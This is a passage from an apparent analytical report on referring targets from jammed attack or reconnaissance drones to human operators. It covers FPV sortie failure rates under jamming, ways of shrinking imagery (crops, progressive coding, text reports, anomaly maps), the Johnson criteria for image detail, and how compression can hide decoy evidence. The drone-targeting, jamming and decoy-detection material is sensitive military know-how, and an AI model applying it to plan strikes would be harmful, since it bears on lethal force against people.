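An FPV pilot needs both the video and control links all the time. The drones had no compass, satellite navigation or inertial sensors to hold a course, so a pilot who lost the video could not see where the drone was going. If the control link failed, the drone could crash even while the video still worked. A drone that flies itself can lose contact for several seconds and still send its picture for referral afterward. Failure rates for FPV drones are therefore a poor direct estimate of how often a referral would fail, although both depend on the same radio conditions near the target.

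Many links failed without jamming. The pilots were often up to 10 km from the target, and obstacles weakened the signal as the drone descended. Even over flat ground, a drone 10 km from a ground-level antenna drops below the radio horizon at a height of about 6 m, and trees and buildings raise that height. Jajcay's team could not attack some targets because they were behind a hill or tall building. Sometimes a pilot flew the drone higher, pointed it at the target and relied on its momentum after losing the signal, but this made it much harder to hit something as small as a doorway.

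The closest view of a possible decoy is usually the most revealing, but a pilot descending towards a suspicious launcher loses the picture just as details such as seams or missing parts become visible. The crew therefore has to check the target from higher up, where it fills fewer pixels in the image.

Friendly drones also interfered with one another. In busy sectors as many as a dozen teams shared a handful of frequencies, and a team sometimes waited half an hour for one to come free. Two drones on the same channel usually meant a crash. FPV crews also share the spectrum with other equipment. *UAV-Mounted Aerial Relays in Military Communications* (2026) lists tactical radios, radars and other data links that interfere with one another when many operate close together.

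Ukrainian jammers also brought down Ukrainian drones. Commanders usually warned Jajcay's team before switching jammers on, and the team then kept its drones on the ground, sometimes for hours. Infantry and vehicle crews had small jammers of their own, and many switched them on at the sound of any drone. This was reasonable, since waiting to find out whose drone it was could be fatal.

Enemy jamming came without warning but was not continuous. In November 2025 a trainer from Typhoon, a drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard, told Defense News that Russian systems could by then cover almost all the frequencies in use, but that shortages of power and people kept them from running day and night (Gosselin-Malo, 2025, *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*). Each side generally tried to identify who was flying before it switched its jammers on. A skilled pilot could therefore hit a target on the first attempt,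 before the jamming started, but a second attempt was much harder.

A referral loses this advantage of speed because the drone has to stay near the target and keep transmitting while a person looks at a picture. This gives the jammer's crew up to a minute to react. Jajcay adds that FPV drones cannot really hover, fly slowly or linger over a target. Waiting for a second opinion would be awkward for such a drone even without jamming.

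Typhoon's analysts looked for gaps in Russian jamming and told pilots which control and video frequencies still worked. When a pilot lost control of a drone, the analysts examined its frequency, route and altitude, and they collected these cases to find patterns. Some crews fitted two or three receivers on separate frequencies so that the drone could switch if one failed. Radios that hop between frequencies automatically were still rare in FPV drones when Jajcay wrote in June 2025.

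### How many FPV sorties fail

Jajcay's statistics on his team's sorties are the most detailed public breakdown of why they failed. In 43% of sorties, the drone reached the right target, hit it and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31%. Ukrainian jamming that the team had not been warned about ended about 3%, and interference from other drones ended at least another 3%. In about 10%, the drone hit the target but the warhead failed.

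If these categories do not overlap, enemy jamming caused slightly more than half of all failures, and radio interference of every kind caused about two thirds. The remaining failures, roughly 10% of sorties, would then be due to dead batteries, collisions, pilot error and signals lost behind terrain. Signal loss behind terrain is hard to distinguish from jamming because in both cases the pilot sees the picture break up or finds that the drone no longer responds, and near a defended target both may contribute.

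The 43% covers only drones that took off. Jajcay puts success at between 20% and 30% when counting requests that the team turned down because of weather, technical faults or interference, which implies that the team declined between 30% and 53% of requests. The 31% understates the full effect of jamming because it leaves out the requests refused for that reason, and he does not say how many there were. However, commanders sometimes insisted on flights when enemy jammers were almost certainly on, which would have raised the 31%.

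These figures come from one team in one sector over six months, and Jajcay gives no total number of sorties. Most of his team's missions were follow-up attacks on targets that a mortar or another drone had already hit, so the pilots generally knew where to look. Pilots searching for unfamiliar targets might have done worse.

Other estimates vary widely. Isegoria's *It really depends on how skillful the pilot is*, a blog post that appears to quote the Typhoon trainer, gives success rates of about 70% to 80% for the best FPV pilots and 40% to 50% for those of middling skill. Jajcay's 43% falls within the second range. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the usual rate at 10% to 20%, compared with 70% to 80% for drones that steer themselves. The think-tank study, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with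 Ukrainian and US manufacturers, attributes the low rate to both electronic warfare and a lack of operator skill. Some interviewees make self-steering systems and have an interest in showing a large difference.

The lowest figure for drone success comes from a Russian anti-drone unit, which told the newspaper Izvestia that 90% of Ukrainian FPV drones near Bakhmut failed to arrive, according to EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks*. The unit had good reason to exaggerate its success, but the report cites distance and terrain as well as jamming, which agrees with Jajcay's account of signals lost near the ground.

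Much of this spread may exist because the sources use different measures. A unit can divide its hits by requests, launches or drones delivered, and Jajcay found that a quarter of the drones had faults that stopped them taking off. A "hit" may mean an explosion on the intended target or just near it. Pilot skill and the number of jammers in the sector also affect the results. For 2024 and 2025, the evidence suggests that an ordinary crew lost more than half its FPV sorties and that jamming was a leading cause, probably the largest. It does not support a single rate for the whole front.

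The public totals for 2026 are much larger but measure something different. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans* reports that Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced 819,737 successful, video-confirmed strikes by FPV and bomber drones in 2025. 112.ua's *Ukraine Holds 1.5-to-1 Edge Over Russia in FPV Drones* reports that Ukrainian drone operators struck nearly 180,000 verified targets in May 2026, 12.7% more than in April. If the two counts use similar definitions, the May figure was more than two and a half times the 2025 monthly average.

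Neither total includes the drones that failed. If each target took one successful sortie, reaching 180,000 targets would have taken about 420,000 sorties at Jajcay's success rate, or 1.2 million at 15%, the middle of the CSIS range for manual control. Reusable bombers make these estimates less certain, because they fly many times and some causes of failure affect them less often. Jamming remains relevant because most Ukrainian FPV drones still appear to depend on radio. The Kyiv Independent describes Ukraine as far less reliant than Russia on drones with fibre-optic cables. No public count for 2026 comparable to Jajcay's gives the share of sorties that jamming defeats, so it is unclear whether newer radios have reduced that share.

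## Sending less: crops, stills and short reports in place of video

A smaller message takes less time to send, and the drone can also send it more slowly to gain protection from jamming. At 50 bits per second, the rate that got an answer through heavy jamming in the running example, a 200-byte text report takes 32 seconds and fits within the 38 seconds left for the downlink. Even a small crop takes far too long at that rate. But the text report contains no picture, so the operator has nothing to judge the launcher by. Every way of shrinking a referral discards some evidence, and software usually selects what to discard.

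### Lower resolution and fewer frames

The simplest method is to reduce the frames per second, pixels per frame or bits per pixel of ordinary video. Halving a frame's width and height leaves a quarter of the pixels. Halving the frame rate cuts the data by less than half, because compressed video mostly records the changes between one frame and the next, and these changes grow when the frames are further apart.

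Shrinking a frame before sending it affects small details most. If each pixel covers 10 cm, a 7 m launcher is 70 pixels long, and a 20 cm gap between a decoy's panels is two pixels wide. If the drone shrinks the frame to a quarter of its width and height, the launcher is about 18 pixels long and may still be recognizable, but the gap is half a pixel wide and probably invisible.

Rudol, Doherty and colleagues (2024), in *UAV-Based Human Body Detector Selection and Fusion for Geolocated Saliency Map Generation*, measured how far video can be compressed before detection software performs worse. They compressed 69 minutes of drone footage of people to rates between 20 Mbit/s and 50 kbit/s in three common formats, then ran pre-trained detectors on more than 8,200 frames for each format and rate. Detection hardly worsened down to 2.5 Mbit/s, or even 1 Mbit/s. Below that, it deteriorated quickly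 with H.264, the oldest of the three formats, and more slowly with VP9 and H.265.

The encoder ran at its fastest setting, so slower encoding would probably have given better pictures at the same rate. Even so, the decline began at 20 to 50 times the rate of the 50 kbit/s link. The experiment tested software that looks for people in civil rescue work, so it does not show what rate a human would need to recognise a military decoy.

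### Sharp crops on a coarse background

A drone can also send full detail around the target and less elsewhere. Detection software draws a box, called a region of interest, around the object. The drone sends the full-detail crop, its coordinates and a coarse copy of the whole frame, and the ground station overlays the crop on the coarse copy. This can save a lot of data, since a 500 by 500 pixel box covers only 3% of a 3840 by 2160 frame. The method fails if the box is in the wrong place or too small.

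Messmer, Kiefer and colleagues designed a drone system for finding people at sea (*UAV-Assisted Maritime Search and Rescue*, 2024). The drone sends a small greyscale image of the whole scene and full-quality crops of possible swimmers and boats. A more powerful detector on the ground then examines the crops, and an operator sees the result.

Researchers compared ways of choosing the crops on 4,235 test images, in which many objects were only about 20 pixels across. To simulate a slow link, they limited the share of each image that the drone could send in full quality. A detector trained on similar sea images found the most objects under almost all of the tighter limits. Saliency detection, which marks the areas that most affect the output of a general-purpose image network, had no training on sea images. It found more objects than the trained detector only when the drone could send about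 60% or more of the image in full quality, and sending that much removes most of the saving in data.

The drone can send even less by leaving out the background. In *Adaptive Data Transport Mechanism for UAV Surveillance Missions in Lossy Environments*, Mehrabi, Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues (2024) divided each frame of a public drone dataset into 64 patches and sent only some of them. The drone first sends four complete frames. A server on the ground finds the target in them, predicts which patches will matter next and sends the selection back to the drone. The server fills the gaps in later frames by interpolation.

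When only 5% of the patches were sent, about three per frame, this method reached an F1 score of 91%, compared with 3% for patches chosen at random. The F1 score is high only if the software finds most of the real objects and reports few false ones. When half of all patches were sent, this method scored 100% and random selection scored 67%.

These results come from tracking a single truck, which the software detected perfectly when it had whole frames. They show that a few well-chosen patches are enough to follow a known object, which is easier than judging whether a suspicious object is real. The method would also be awkward in the running example. Sending four reduced frames of 100 kB each takes 64 seconds at 50 kbit/s, by which time the answer is no longer useful. The server's choice of patches also has to reach the drone over the uplink, which is often more exposed than the downlink,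 and if jamming destroys the three chosen patches, nothing useful is left. Despite the paper's title, the experiment varied the number of patches sent and did not measure losses on a real link.

A newer pilot study suggests that crops can be very small. In *Hybrid Visual Telemetry for Bandwidth-Constrained Robotic Vision*, Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026) added sharp stills to a 0.8 Mbit/s video of road traffic. The crops averaged about 1.4 or 1.5 kB, depending on the selection rule, and made up only 1.5% to 3.1% of the total data. A crop that size takes about a quarter of a second to send at 50 kbit/s, but the video it accompanies would need 16 times that rate.

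The benefit was also small. Under a strict rule that sent 59 crops, a classifier's average confidence was 0.005 lower on the sent crops than on crops from the compressed video. Under a looser rule that sent 110, it was 0.016 higher. Trukhina and Vashkelis tested one video sequence, used a classifier that had not been trained on aerial traffic pictures, and measured its confidence but not its accuracy. They also sent the crops in addition to the video, so the pilot does not show whether using the same extra bits to improve the video would have worked as well.

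### A rough picture first, then a sharper one

Progressive coding arranges a compressed picture so that the first bits give a rough version of the whole and later bits sharpen it. The receiver can stop when the picture is good enough, or ask for more detail in one area. The JPEG 2000 image format works this way. *Streamlined Hybrid Annotation Framework Using Scalable Codestream for Bandwidth-Restricted UAV Object Detection* (El Khoury, Godelaine and colleagues, 2024) used it to divide work between software and a human.

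In their system, the drone divides a picture into tiles and stores each at five levels of resolution. It multiplies the data rate by the time allowed to find how many bits it can send, then sends the whole picture at the highest level that fits. Software on the ground looks for objects and ranks its detections by confidence. The ground station then requests sharper versions of the tiles with the least confident detections, as many as the remaining bits allow, and a human examines them.

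The test used 60-megapixel satellite pictures of airports, in which the software looked for civilian aircraft. The table compares the method with sending every tile at full resolution. Recall is the share of the aircraft found, so a drop of 0.1 means the system missed another 10 aircraft in every 100.

| Data rate | 3 minutes to send | 10 minutes to send | 30 minutes to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 176 kbit/s | 7.1 times faster, recall down 0.257 | 3.7 times faster, recall down 0.112 | 1.5 times faster, recall down 0.028 |
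| 88 kbit/s | 25.4 times faster, recall down 0.350 | 7.3 times faster, recall down 0.148 | 3.0 times faster, recall down 0.028 |
| 22 kbit/s | No picture arrives | 34.4 times faster, recall down 0.359 | 11.3 times faster, recall down 0.115 |

The largest gain in speed came with the largest loss of recall. At 22 kbit/s, a link can carry only about 495 kB in three minutes, which was too little for even the roughest version. El Khoury and colleagues tested only five images. They calculated the times rather than measuring people at work, and assumed a link that loses no data and a human who takes half a minute per tile.

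The method suits a referral better when the picture is much smaller. In the running example, an operator who needs two looks has 16 seconds of sending time. A rough 20 kB image of the whole frame takes 3.2 seconds to send, which leaves 12.8 seconds for an 80 kB close-up of whatever the operator picks. If the first look is enough, the drone does not send the close-up.

Progressive coding is most vulnerable to data loss at the start of the message. *QoE Optimization for Semantic Self-Correcting Video Transmission in Multi-UAV Networks* (2025) describes this problem in layered video, where the receiver cannot use the sharper layers without the base layer. A short burst of jamming that blocks the base layer can therefore make everything sent after it useless. The drone can reduce this risk by giving the base layer more error correction or sending it twice. Repeating the 20 kB frame would take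 another 3.2 seconds.

### Reports and learned signatures

A text report, the smallest kind of referral that a person can read, replaces the picture with the software's conclusion: the object's class, its position, the time and a confidence score. *Method of UAV Inspection of Photovoltaic Modules* (Lysyi, Sachenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone system that uses such reports when inspecting solar panels for faults. Software on the drone compares thermal and colour images, merges repeated sightings of the same fault and sends a short structured message about each fault, with links to images for manual checking.

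Lysyi and colleagues claim that this reduces the data rate by "several orders of magnitude", but in their tests traffic fell by only about two thirds, from 14.5 to 5.4 MB per minute in one and from 13.2 to 4.3 MB per minute in the other. The reduced rate in the first test is still 720 kbit/s, enough for 27,000 reports of 200 bytes every minute, so the link was probably carrying much more than short reports.

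The same study shows how a report can hide a mistake. In a field check of 20 panels, the system found 96% of the faults that technicians found by hand, but on one panel it reported two faults where the technicians found five. Someone who read only the report would have had no reason to suspect the other three. A picture gives the reader a chance to notice what the software missed. Rudol and colleagues partly address this problem with a map that combines detections from several drones and also records where the software looked and found nothing. The reader can then tell searched areas from unsearched ones, but the map does not reveal a target that the software missed.

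A drone can also send a learned signature, a list of numbers in which a neural network summarises the image. A list of 512 numbers at two bytes each takes about 0.16 seconds to send at 50 kbit/s. A computer on the ground can compare the signature with those of known vehicles. A person cannot read it, so the operator again gets a machine's conclusion.

Some systems use a second network to turn the numbers back into a picture. In *Robust Semantic Transmission for Low-Altitude UAVs* (2026), the drone divides the numbers into blocks and uses a forecast of signal quality to decide when to send each one. A generative decoder then rebuilds the image. Sudden jamming would make the forecast wrong. Generative decoders are also risky because they fill gaps with plausible detail. A decoder trained on many pictures of launchers could turn a blurred decoy into a convincing launcher. *QoE Optimization for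 Semantic Self-Correcting Video Transmission in Multi-UAV Networks* mentions occasional errors of meaning as a known drawback of such coding. Operators should at least know when a picture has been rebuilt.

### Anomaly maps and stored originals

Between a picture and a report lies a map that gives each pixel a score for how unusual it is. Watson, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *A real-time UAS hyperspectral anomaly detection system*, built such a system with US Army funding and tested it in flight in 2025. Their camera divides visible and near-infrared light into 300 narrow bands, which produces far too much data to transmit. Software on the drone scores each pixel as follows:

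δ = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

Here s is the pixel's brightness in each band, μ is the average over a strip of 1,000 image lines, and Σ describes how much the bands vary, separately and together. A pixel gets a high score δ if it differs from the average in bands where the rest of the strip varies little. The drone sends the score and an ordinary colour for every pixel, which cuts the data rate from 807 to 7.17 Mbit/s. At 50 kbit/s, a strip that takes four seconds to record would still take almost ten minutes to send, so the drone could send only a small part of the map.

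Each strip appeared on the operator's screen an average of 14.6 seconds after it began. Over a lawn in Memphis, the system clearly marked an inflatable tank, along with traffic cones and drainage grates. In data from an earlier flight in Texas, the same method missed a black vehicle. The score measures how unusual a material is for its surroundings, so a real tank on a lawn might score as high as an inflatable one. The score can draw attention to an object, but the operator still has to decide whether the object is a decoy.

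These flights also measured data loss on a real link. For every 50 packets, the drone sent 25 extra ones, and the ground station could rebuild the data from any 50 of the 75. Within 200 m, about 98% of the image lines arrived. In a longer test, with trees in the way and distances of up to 2.5 km, only 44% arrived on the worse legs and 99% on a better leg that reached 1.7 km. Range, trees and antenna position caused these losses, so the figures do not show how the system would perform under jamming.

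The ground station coloured missing lines black and gave them an anomaly score of zero, the same score as average ground. This could be dangerous when a target is referred to an operator, who might mistake a gap in the data for an empty field, so the display should mark gaps clearly.

Watson and colleagues also saved the complete original data on the drone. Storage lets the drone send a small message at once and keep the rest until the link returns. A full photograph would arrive too late for the decision about the launcher, but analysts could use it to check whether the crop gave a fair impression, and engineers could use it to retrain the software. An attack drone that explodes on its target destroys its stored pictures, unless it has already sent them to another aircraft.

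### The software that chooses the evidence

Most of these experiments used civilian subjects, such as swimmers, solar panels and parked airliners, and nobody was trying to deceive the camera. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the methods would work against military decoys. The inflatable tank in Memphis is the closest case, but it stood in the open and nobody tried to hide it.

The operator is supposed to catch the detection software's errors but sees only what that software, or similar software on the ground, selects. If a decoy has fooled the software, the same error can affect which evidence the operator sees.

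The software may never flag the object at all. El Khoury and colleagues' method shows how this happens even in a system designed to refer doubtful cases. It ranks the boxes that the software has drawn, starting with the least confident. An aircraft that the software misses in the rough picture has no box and no score, so a human never receives a sharp view of it on that account. Trukhina and Vashkelis propose a rule with a similar weakness. It gives each possible crop a score:

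score = (0.5 × uncertainty + 0.3 × smallness + 0.2 × novelty) / size in bits

Suppose each quality is scored from 0 to 1. A small, blurred bush that has just come into view could score 1 on all three, for a weighted total of 1 before the division. A large, convincing decoy that has also just appeared might score 0 for uncertainty and smallness, for a total of 0.2. If their crops are the same size, the bush has five times the decoy's priority.

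The software may also select the right object but crop out the evidence a reviewer needs to tell whether it is real. In the Memphis test, the best evidence that the tank was a balloon was the extension cord powering its inflator, which appeared on the anomaly map. A tight crop around the tank would have removed most of the cord. Tyre tracks, crew members and support vehicles are also likely to lie outside the crop. A text report such as "launcher, 91%" is worse still, because it repeats any mistake the software made and adds a number that makes it look more reliable. Lysyi and colleagues apply the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" to their own system.

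### Partial remedies

A coarse view of the whole frame gives the operator some context that the software did not select. Messmer and colleagues also let the operator request a sharp crop of any area the software may have missed. This provides a check on the software because a person chooses the evidence, but it requires a working uplink and time for a second exchange. A thin cord may also be invisible in the coarse frame, so the operator may not know where to look.

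Wider crops can be sent without a request. Doubling a crop's width and height quadruples its area, so at the same compression a 12.5 kB crop grows to about 50 kB and takes 8 seconds to send instead of 2. The running example has just enough time for two crops of that size, even with two looks. Messmer and colleagues tried something similar by training a detector to draw boxes at least 500 pixels wide, in case other objects were nearby. Under tight limits it usually found fewer objects than the ordinary detector, because each large box used more of the budget.

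The drone can send a random sample of the scenes that its software doesn't flag. If it sends one in 20, the operator has only a 5% chance of seeing any particular decoy that the software missed, so sampling is a poor way to correct a single decision. But over 100 such misses, about five would reach the operator, which could be enough to reveal that a new decoy or paint pattern is fooling the software.

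These samples need a guaranteed place on the link. *Perception-Aware Communication Middleware for Distributed Visual Perception in UAV Swarms* (2026) describes a system that sends image fragments in order of priority. A long burst of urgent images could block everything else, so each packet has a counter that rises while it waits. Reserving 5% of a 50 kbit/s link would be simpler and would allow one 12.5 kB sample every 40 seconds.

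A second sensor can help if its errors differ from those of the first. On a public set of solar-panel images, Lysyi and colleagues' software achieved an average precision of 0.740 with colour images and 0.780 with thermal ones. Simply combining the two raised this to 0.846, and further improvements brought it to 0.903. For a referral, the drone should send both views separately, because a combined score can hide a disagreement that the operator needs to see. Sending two small crops takes 4 seconds. Each sensor's software should also choose its own crop. If the colour camera's software chooses both, the thermal crop may leave out the same clue as the colour one.

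## What an operator can judge from a reduced picture

A cropped image of a suspected launcher can reach the operator in two seconds and still be too coarse to judge. Since the 1950s, when the US military was developing image intensifiers for seeing in poor light, engineers have studied how much detail people need in an image. Most of that research asked people to find a vehicle or name its type, which is easier than deciding whether it is real.

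### The Johnson criteria

In 1958 John Johnson, of the US Army's laboratories at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, published a way to express the detail in a picture as a number. *Introductory Review of Target Discrimination Criteria* (Donohue, 1991) describes the method. Johnson moved a target away until trained observers could only just detect it. At that distance he showed them a pattern of dark and light bars with the same contrast as the target, and made the bars finer until the observers could barely separate them. He then counted how many line pairs (one dark bar and one light) fitted across the target's smallest dimension, and repeated this for harder tasks.

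The table gives his averages for nine targets: seven vehicles, a howitzer and a standing soldier. The last column is based on two pixels per line pair, the minimum a digital picture needs to show one.

| Task | What the observer can tell | Line pairs | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something is there | 1.0 | 2 |
| Orientation | Roughly which way it points | 1.4 | 3 |
| Recognition | Its class, such as truck or tank | 4.0 | 8 |
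| Identification | Its type, such as pickup truck | 6.4 | 13 |

Individual targets differed widely. Identification took 5.0 line pairs for a half-track but 8.0 for a truck. In 1974 Johnson and his colleague Walter Lawson lowered the figure for recognition to 3.0 and warned against treating any of the values as rigid.

Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, explain that each value gives a group of observers a 50% chance of success. They also give a formula for other amounts of detail:

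P = rᴱ / (1 + rᴱ), where r = N / N₅₀ and E = 2.7 + 0.7r

P is the chance of success with unlimited time, N is the number of line pairs across the target, and N₅₀ is the number that gives a 50% chance.

For a 50% chance of identifying a launcher 2.5 m high, seen from the side, an operator needs 6.4 line pairs, or about 13 pixels, across its height, so each pixel can cover roughly 0.19 m. A 90% chance needs 11.2 line pairs and pixels of about 0.11 m, which triples the number of pixels for the same area and roughly triples the time to send them. With 10 cm pixels, the formula gives a 94% chance, but this falls to 10% if the drone shrinks the picture to a quarter of its width and height.

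These figures fall when the operator has limited time to search for the target. The formula then multiplies P by 1 − e^(−t/τ), where t is the viewing time and τ is the average time to find the target. If that average is 10 seconds, a 20-second look gives 86% of P. A crop avoids most of this loss by showing the operator where to look.

The criteria are only a rough guide. Donohue points out that Johnson worked in a laboratory and did not publish his raw data or say how experienced his observers were, though experience can matter a great deal. In later experiments by Herschel Self, some people consistently found targets two to three times faster than others. *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance* (Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers, 2004) calls the criteria "fundamentally flawed" because they depend only on the finest pattern a viewer can resolve, so two pictures can get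 the same score even if one shows the vehicle's larger features much less clearly. The paper's replacement measure gives more accurate predictions, but line pairs are still convenient for a first estimate.

### Why a decoy needs finer detail

An operator can meet Johnson's standard for identification and still mistake a good decoy for the launcher it imitates. When a suspicious target is referred to an operator, the size of the decoy's flaws therefore matters more than the size of the vehicle. Sjaardema and colleagues describe a similar effect with real equipment: in a 1970 study, observers had to make out particular features of an aircraft, such as the engine intakes of an F-100 fighter, to identify its type.

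By Johnson's figures, an observer needs two pixels across the 20 cm gap between the decoy's two panels to notice that something is there (10 cm per pixel), and eight to recognise what it is (2.5 cm per pixel). Johnson measured whole targets, so applying his criteria to a gap is a stretch, but the comparison shows that 0.19 m pixels are far too coarse for the task.

A 12.5 kB crop at 1.6 bits per pixel contains 62,500 pixels, a square 250 pixels wide. With 10 cm pixels it covers 25 m of ground, enough for the launcher and its surroundings. With 2.5 cm pixels it covers just over 6 m, less than the launcher's 7 m length. Covering the full 25 m at the finer scale would take 200 kB, or 32 seconds at 50 kbit/s. The running example allows enough time to send one picture of that size, but not two.

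People beside the launcher are also hard to judge. Johnson's values for a standing soldier were 1.5 line pairs for detection and 3.8 for recognition. For a person 0.5 m wide, 10 cm pixels give an 88% chance of noticing an object but only a 21% chance of recognising it as a person. The operator would probably see a small blob and be unable to tell a bystander from a crate.

Other evidence, such as heat or tyre tracks, can make up for some of the missing detail. Movement takes little data to report. *Semantics First, Pixels Later* (2026) tests a format that sends the position of each moving object in 6 bytes, plus 15 bytes of headers per packet. A packet with one object takes about 3 milliseconds to send at 50 kbit/s and 3.4 seconds at 50 bits per second. A series of positions can show that a launcher drove off under its own power, which few inflatable decoys can do, but a decoy's owners may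 also tow or carry it.

### Experiments with compressed video

*Video Bandwidth Reduction/Compression Research for the Army Remotely Piloted Vehicle System* (Agin, Hershberger and Lukosevicius, 1980) reports one of the most detailed public experiments on people viewing compressed drone video. The US Army expected the enemy to jam its planned reconnaissance drone and wanted to know how far it could compress the video. The participants were 12 Hughes Aircraft staff members, all of whom had taken part in similar research. Each saw 15 aerial scenes containing a tank, armoured personnel carrier, self-propelled gun, truck or jeep, either alone or in a group of ten. The target began three scan lines (rows of the television picture) high, and the experimenter magnified it in steps until the participant named it.

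The researchers compressed the pictures to five levels, from 6 bits per pixel down to 0.4. Compression down to 1.6 bits made little difference, and participants needed an average of 9.3 scan lines to recognise a target. They needed 13.2 lines at 0.8 bits and 22.3 at 0.4 bits. They found only 76% of the single vehicles at 0.4 bits, but they found the groups of ten at every level.

Heavy compression may save no data, as these figures show. The data needed to cover a given area is proportional to the bits per pixel times the square of the number of lines across the target. A picture at 0.8 bits per pixel needs as much data as one at 1.6, because it needs more pixels to be equally useful. A picture at 0.4 bits per pixel needs 44% more data than either. Modern codecs give much better pictures at the same number of bits, so the point at which further compression stops saving data has certainly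 moved.

Viewing angle had almost as large an effect as compression. Participants needed 9.1 lines for a vehicle seen from the side and 16.7 for one turned 45 degrees. A drone that can choose its position may therefore help the operator more by flying to the vehicle's side than by sending a larger picture.

In a second test, with six participants, the researchers masked everything outside an 18 m wide window around the vehicle, much as cropping the image would. Participants then recognised the vehicle with fewer lines than they needed in the full scene.

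All of the vehicles in the experiment were plastic scale models, photographed and combined with aerial pictures of New York State. The researchers did not ask participants whether any target was real, and they counted "tank" as the correct answer for a model tank.

Other studies of that period broadly agree. *Application of Operator Video Bandwidth Compression/Reduction Research to RPV System Design* (Hershberger and Farnochi, 1981) reviewed six experiments on compression. With the Army's chosen method, people performed as well or nearly as well at 1.5 to 2 bits per pixel. With two other methods, performance fell by 6% to 21% at 2 bits per pixel. In one experiment, jamming that corrupted one bit in a hundred did not affect how well people recognised vehicles. Such errors may do more damage to modern video, because each frame is predicted from earlier ones and an error can spread.

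### Frame rate and delay

People can recognise a vehicle at low frame rates. In *Bandwidth Compression*, Swistak (1979) divided 48 observers into four groups of 12 and showed each group one level of compression at five frame rates. Hershberger and Farnochi review what appears to be the same experiment and report that the average distance at which observers detected a target hardly changed between 1 and 30 frames per second.

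Another experiment in their review tested frame rates as low as 0.23 per second, or about one frame every four seconds. Operators watched simulated video from a drone flying at 207 m/s and looked for large fixed targets, such as bridges and refineries, which they had studied beforehand. They recognised the targets later at the lowest rate, but only because they had to wait for the first picture. When the researchers subtracted that delay, frame rate made no difference. The drone flew about 1.5 km during the wait, compared with 14 m at 7.5 frames per second. In the running example, the same wait of about 7 seconds would use up almost a fifth of the 38 seconds available for sending, and the drone would fly some 200 m in that time.

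*Review of Low Frame Rate Effects on Human Performance* (Chen and Thropp, 2007) seems to contradict these earlier results. It summarises more than 50 studies and finds strong support for a threshold of about 15 frames per second, with acceptable performance at about 10 for many tasks. Much of the difference is probably because many of the tasks required people to control something while watching it. Someone steering a camera needs to see the result of each movement, whereas a parked launcher looks much the same from one frame to the next.

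In a separate test of camera steering by Agin and colleagues, operators who searched an area by steering the camera needed about 2 frames per second, which leaves about 3 kB per frame on a 50 kbit/s link. Once they had found the target, they could centre it at 0.12 frames per second, about one frame every eight seconds, if the software kept the ground still on the screen and marked where the camera would point next. On a slow link, the operator should therefore mark a point on a still picture and let the drone aim the camera.

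At very low data rates, the choice between more frames and sharper frames may matter less than the total number of bits. *Semantics First, Pixels Later* compares drone video at 5 and 30 frames per second, all at about 31 kbit/s. Answers to questions about the video were 66.2% accurate at the lower frame rate, and 66.8% and 68.0% accurate in two versions at the higher one. Software appears to have answered the questions, so this is only weak evidence about people.

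An operator needs moving pictures to judge behaviour. US image analysts rate video by the tasks they can perform with it, on a scale called Video NIIRS. *Loss of interpretability due to compression effects* (Young, Bakir and colleagues, 2010) reports that every task on that scale includes a dynamic component that requires video. *UAV Imagery Frame Rate and Resolution Requirements Study* (Swartz, Wallace and colleagues) used real mission imagery and found that cutting either frame rate or resolution made operators worse at detecting, recognising and tracking military targets. Frame rate mattered more for some measures and resolution for others.

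Most of the published measurements of people viewing compressed drone video are more than 40 years old. Newer experiments address other limits. *Determining Human Perceptual Envelope in Fixed Wing UAV Surveillance* tests operators at three flying speeds and five altitudes, because flying lower makes the target look larger but leaves it on the screen for less time. Neither the old experiments nor the newer ones described here measured how often a person can tell a military decoy from the real vehicle over a slow link.

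### How compression can mislead

Compression can remove the detail that caused an image to be flagged. Image classifiers sometimes fail because of adversarial perturbations, which are small, coordinated changes to many pixels that can be too faint for a person to see. These perturbations are mainly a danger when an attacker can alter the digital image, since distance, lighting and camera blur tend to destroy faint patterns on a real vehicle.

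Common formats such as JPEG divide a picture into small blocks and describe each block as a mixture of light and dark patterns. The encoder then rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a step size. If the step is 40 and an attacker raises a pattern's strength from 85 to 97, both values round to 80 and the change disappears. Rounding can also enlarge a change. If the attacker raises the strength from 95 to 107, the rounded value goes from 80 to 120, so a change of 12 becomes a change of 40.

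If compression removes the change, the operator sees an ordinary picture of a truck and cannot tell why the software flagged it. The operator may still identify the truck correctly, and might well have missed the change in the original too. But the operator may also take the clean picture as proof of a false alarm, when someone may have tampered with the video. The drone can reduce this risk by running its check again on the compressed copy. If only the original raises a flag, the drone can report that in a few bytes.

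Painted patterns stay visible as long as the pixels are small enough. If a truck has black and white stripes 30 cm wide, each stripe is three pixels wide when a pixel covers 10 cm. When a pixel covers 40 cm, the stripes blend into grey. The operator then sees a plain grey truck and can identify it correctly, but cannot tell why the software hesitated.

Reducing the picture helps physical decoys most, because the false outline stays visible even when the details that would reveal the decoy, such as a seam, a rope or a power cord, are lost. Heavier compression has a similar effect even if the number of pixels stays the same, because it discards fine, low-contrast detail first.

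Compression can also add false evidence. Rudol and colleagues show frames of search-and-rescue video at 50 kbit/s with visible degradation in all three tested formats, including the square blocks typical of overloaded codecs. In a picture of a launcher, the straight edge of a block could look like a seam between panels, and the operator might reject a real target. A second still with the crop shifted by half a block would help, because the block edges would move relative to the vehicle and a real seam would not.

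An operator can tell from the blocks and blur left by an ordinary codec that the picture is poor. A picture from a generative decoder may look sharp even where the detail was not in the original. Public experiments that test people on images of decoys rebuilt in this way are hard to find, so the size of the risk is unknown. Until someone measures it, an ordinary codec is safer for referrals, even if the picture looks worse.

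### Whether a snapshot permits an informed choice

Defense One's *The US Military's Drone Swarm Strategy Just Passed a Key Test*, an article on the 2018 tests of CODE, says it is "hard to imagine" that an armed drone with minimal bandwidth could send back enough information for a commander to make an informed choice. Scharre, however, estimates that an untrained person could recognise military vehicles in a snapshot of 10 to 20 kB.

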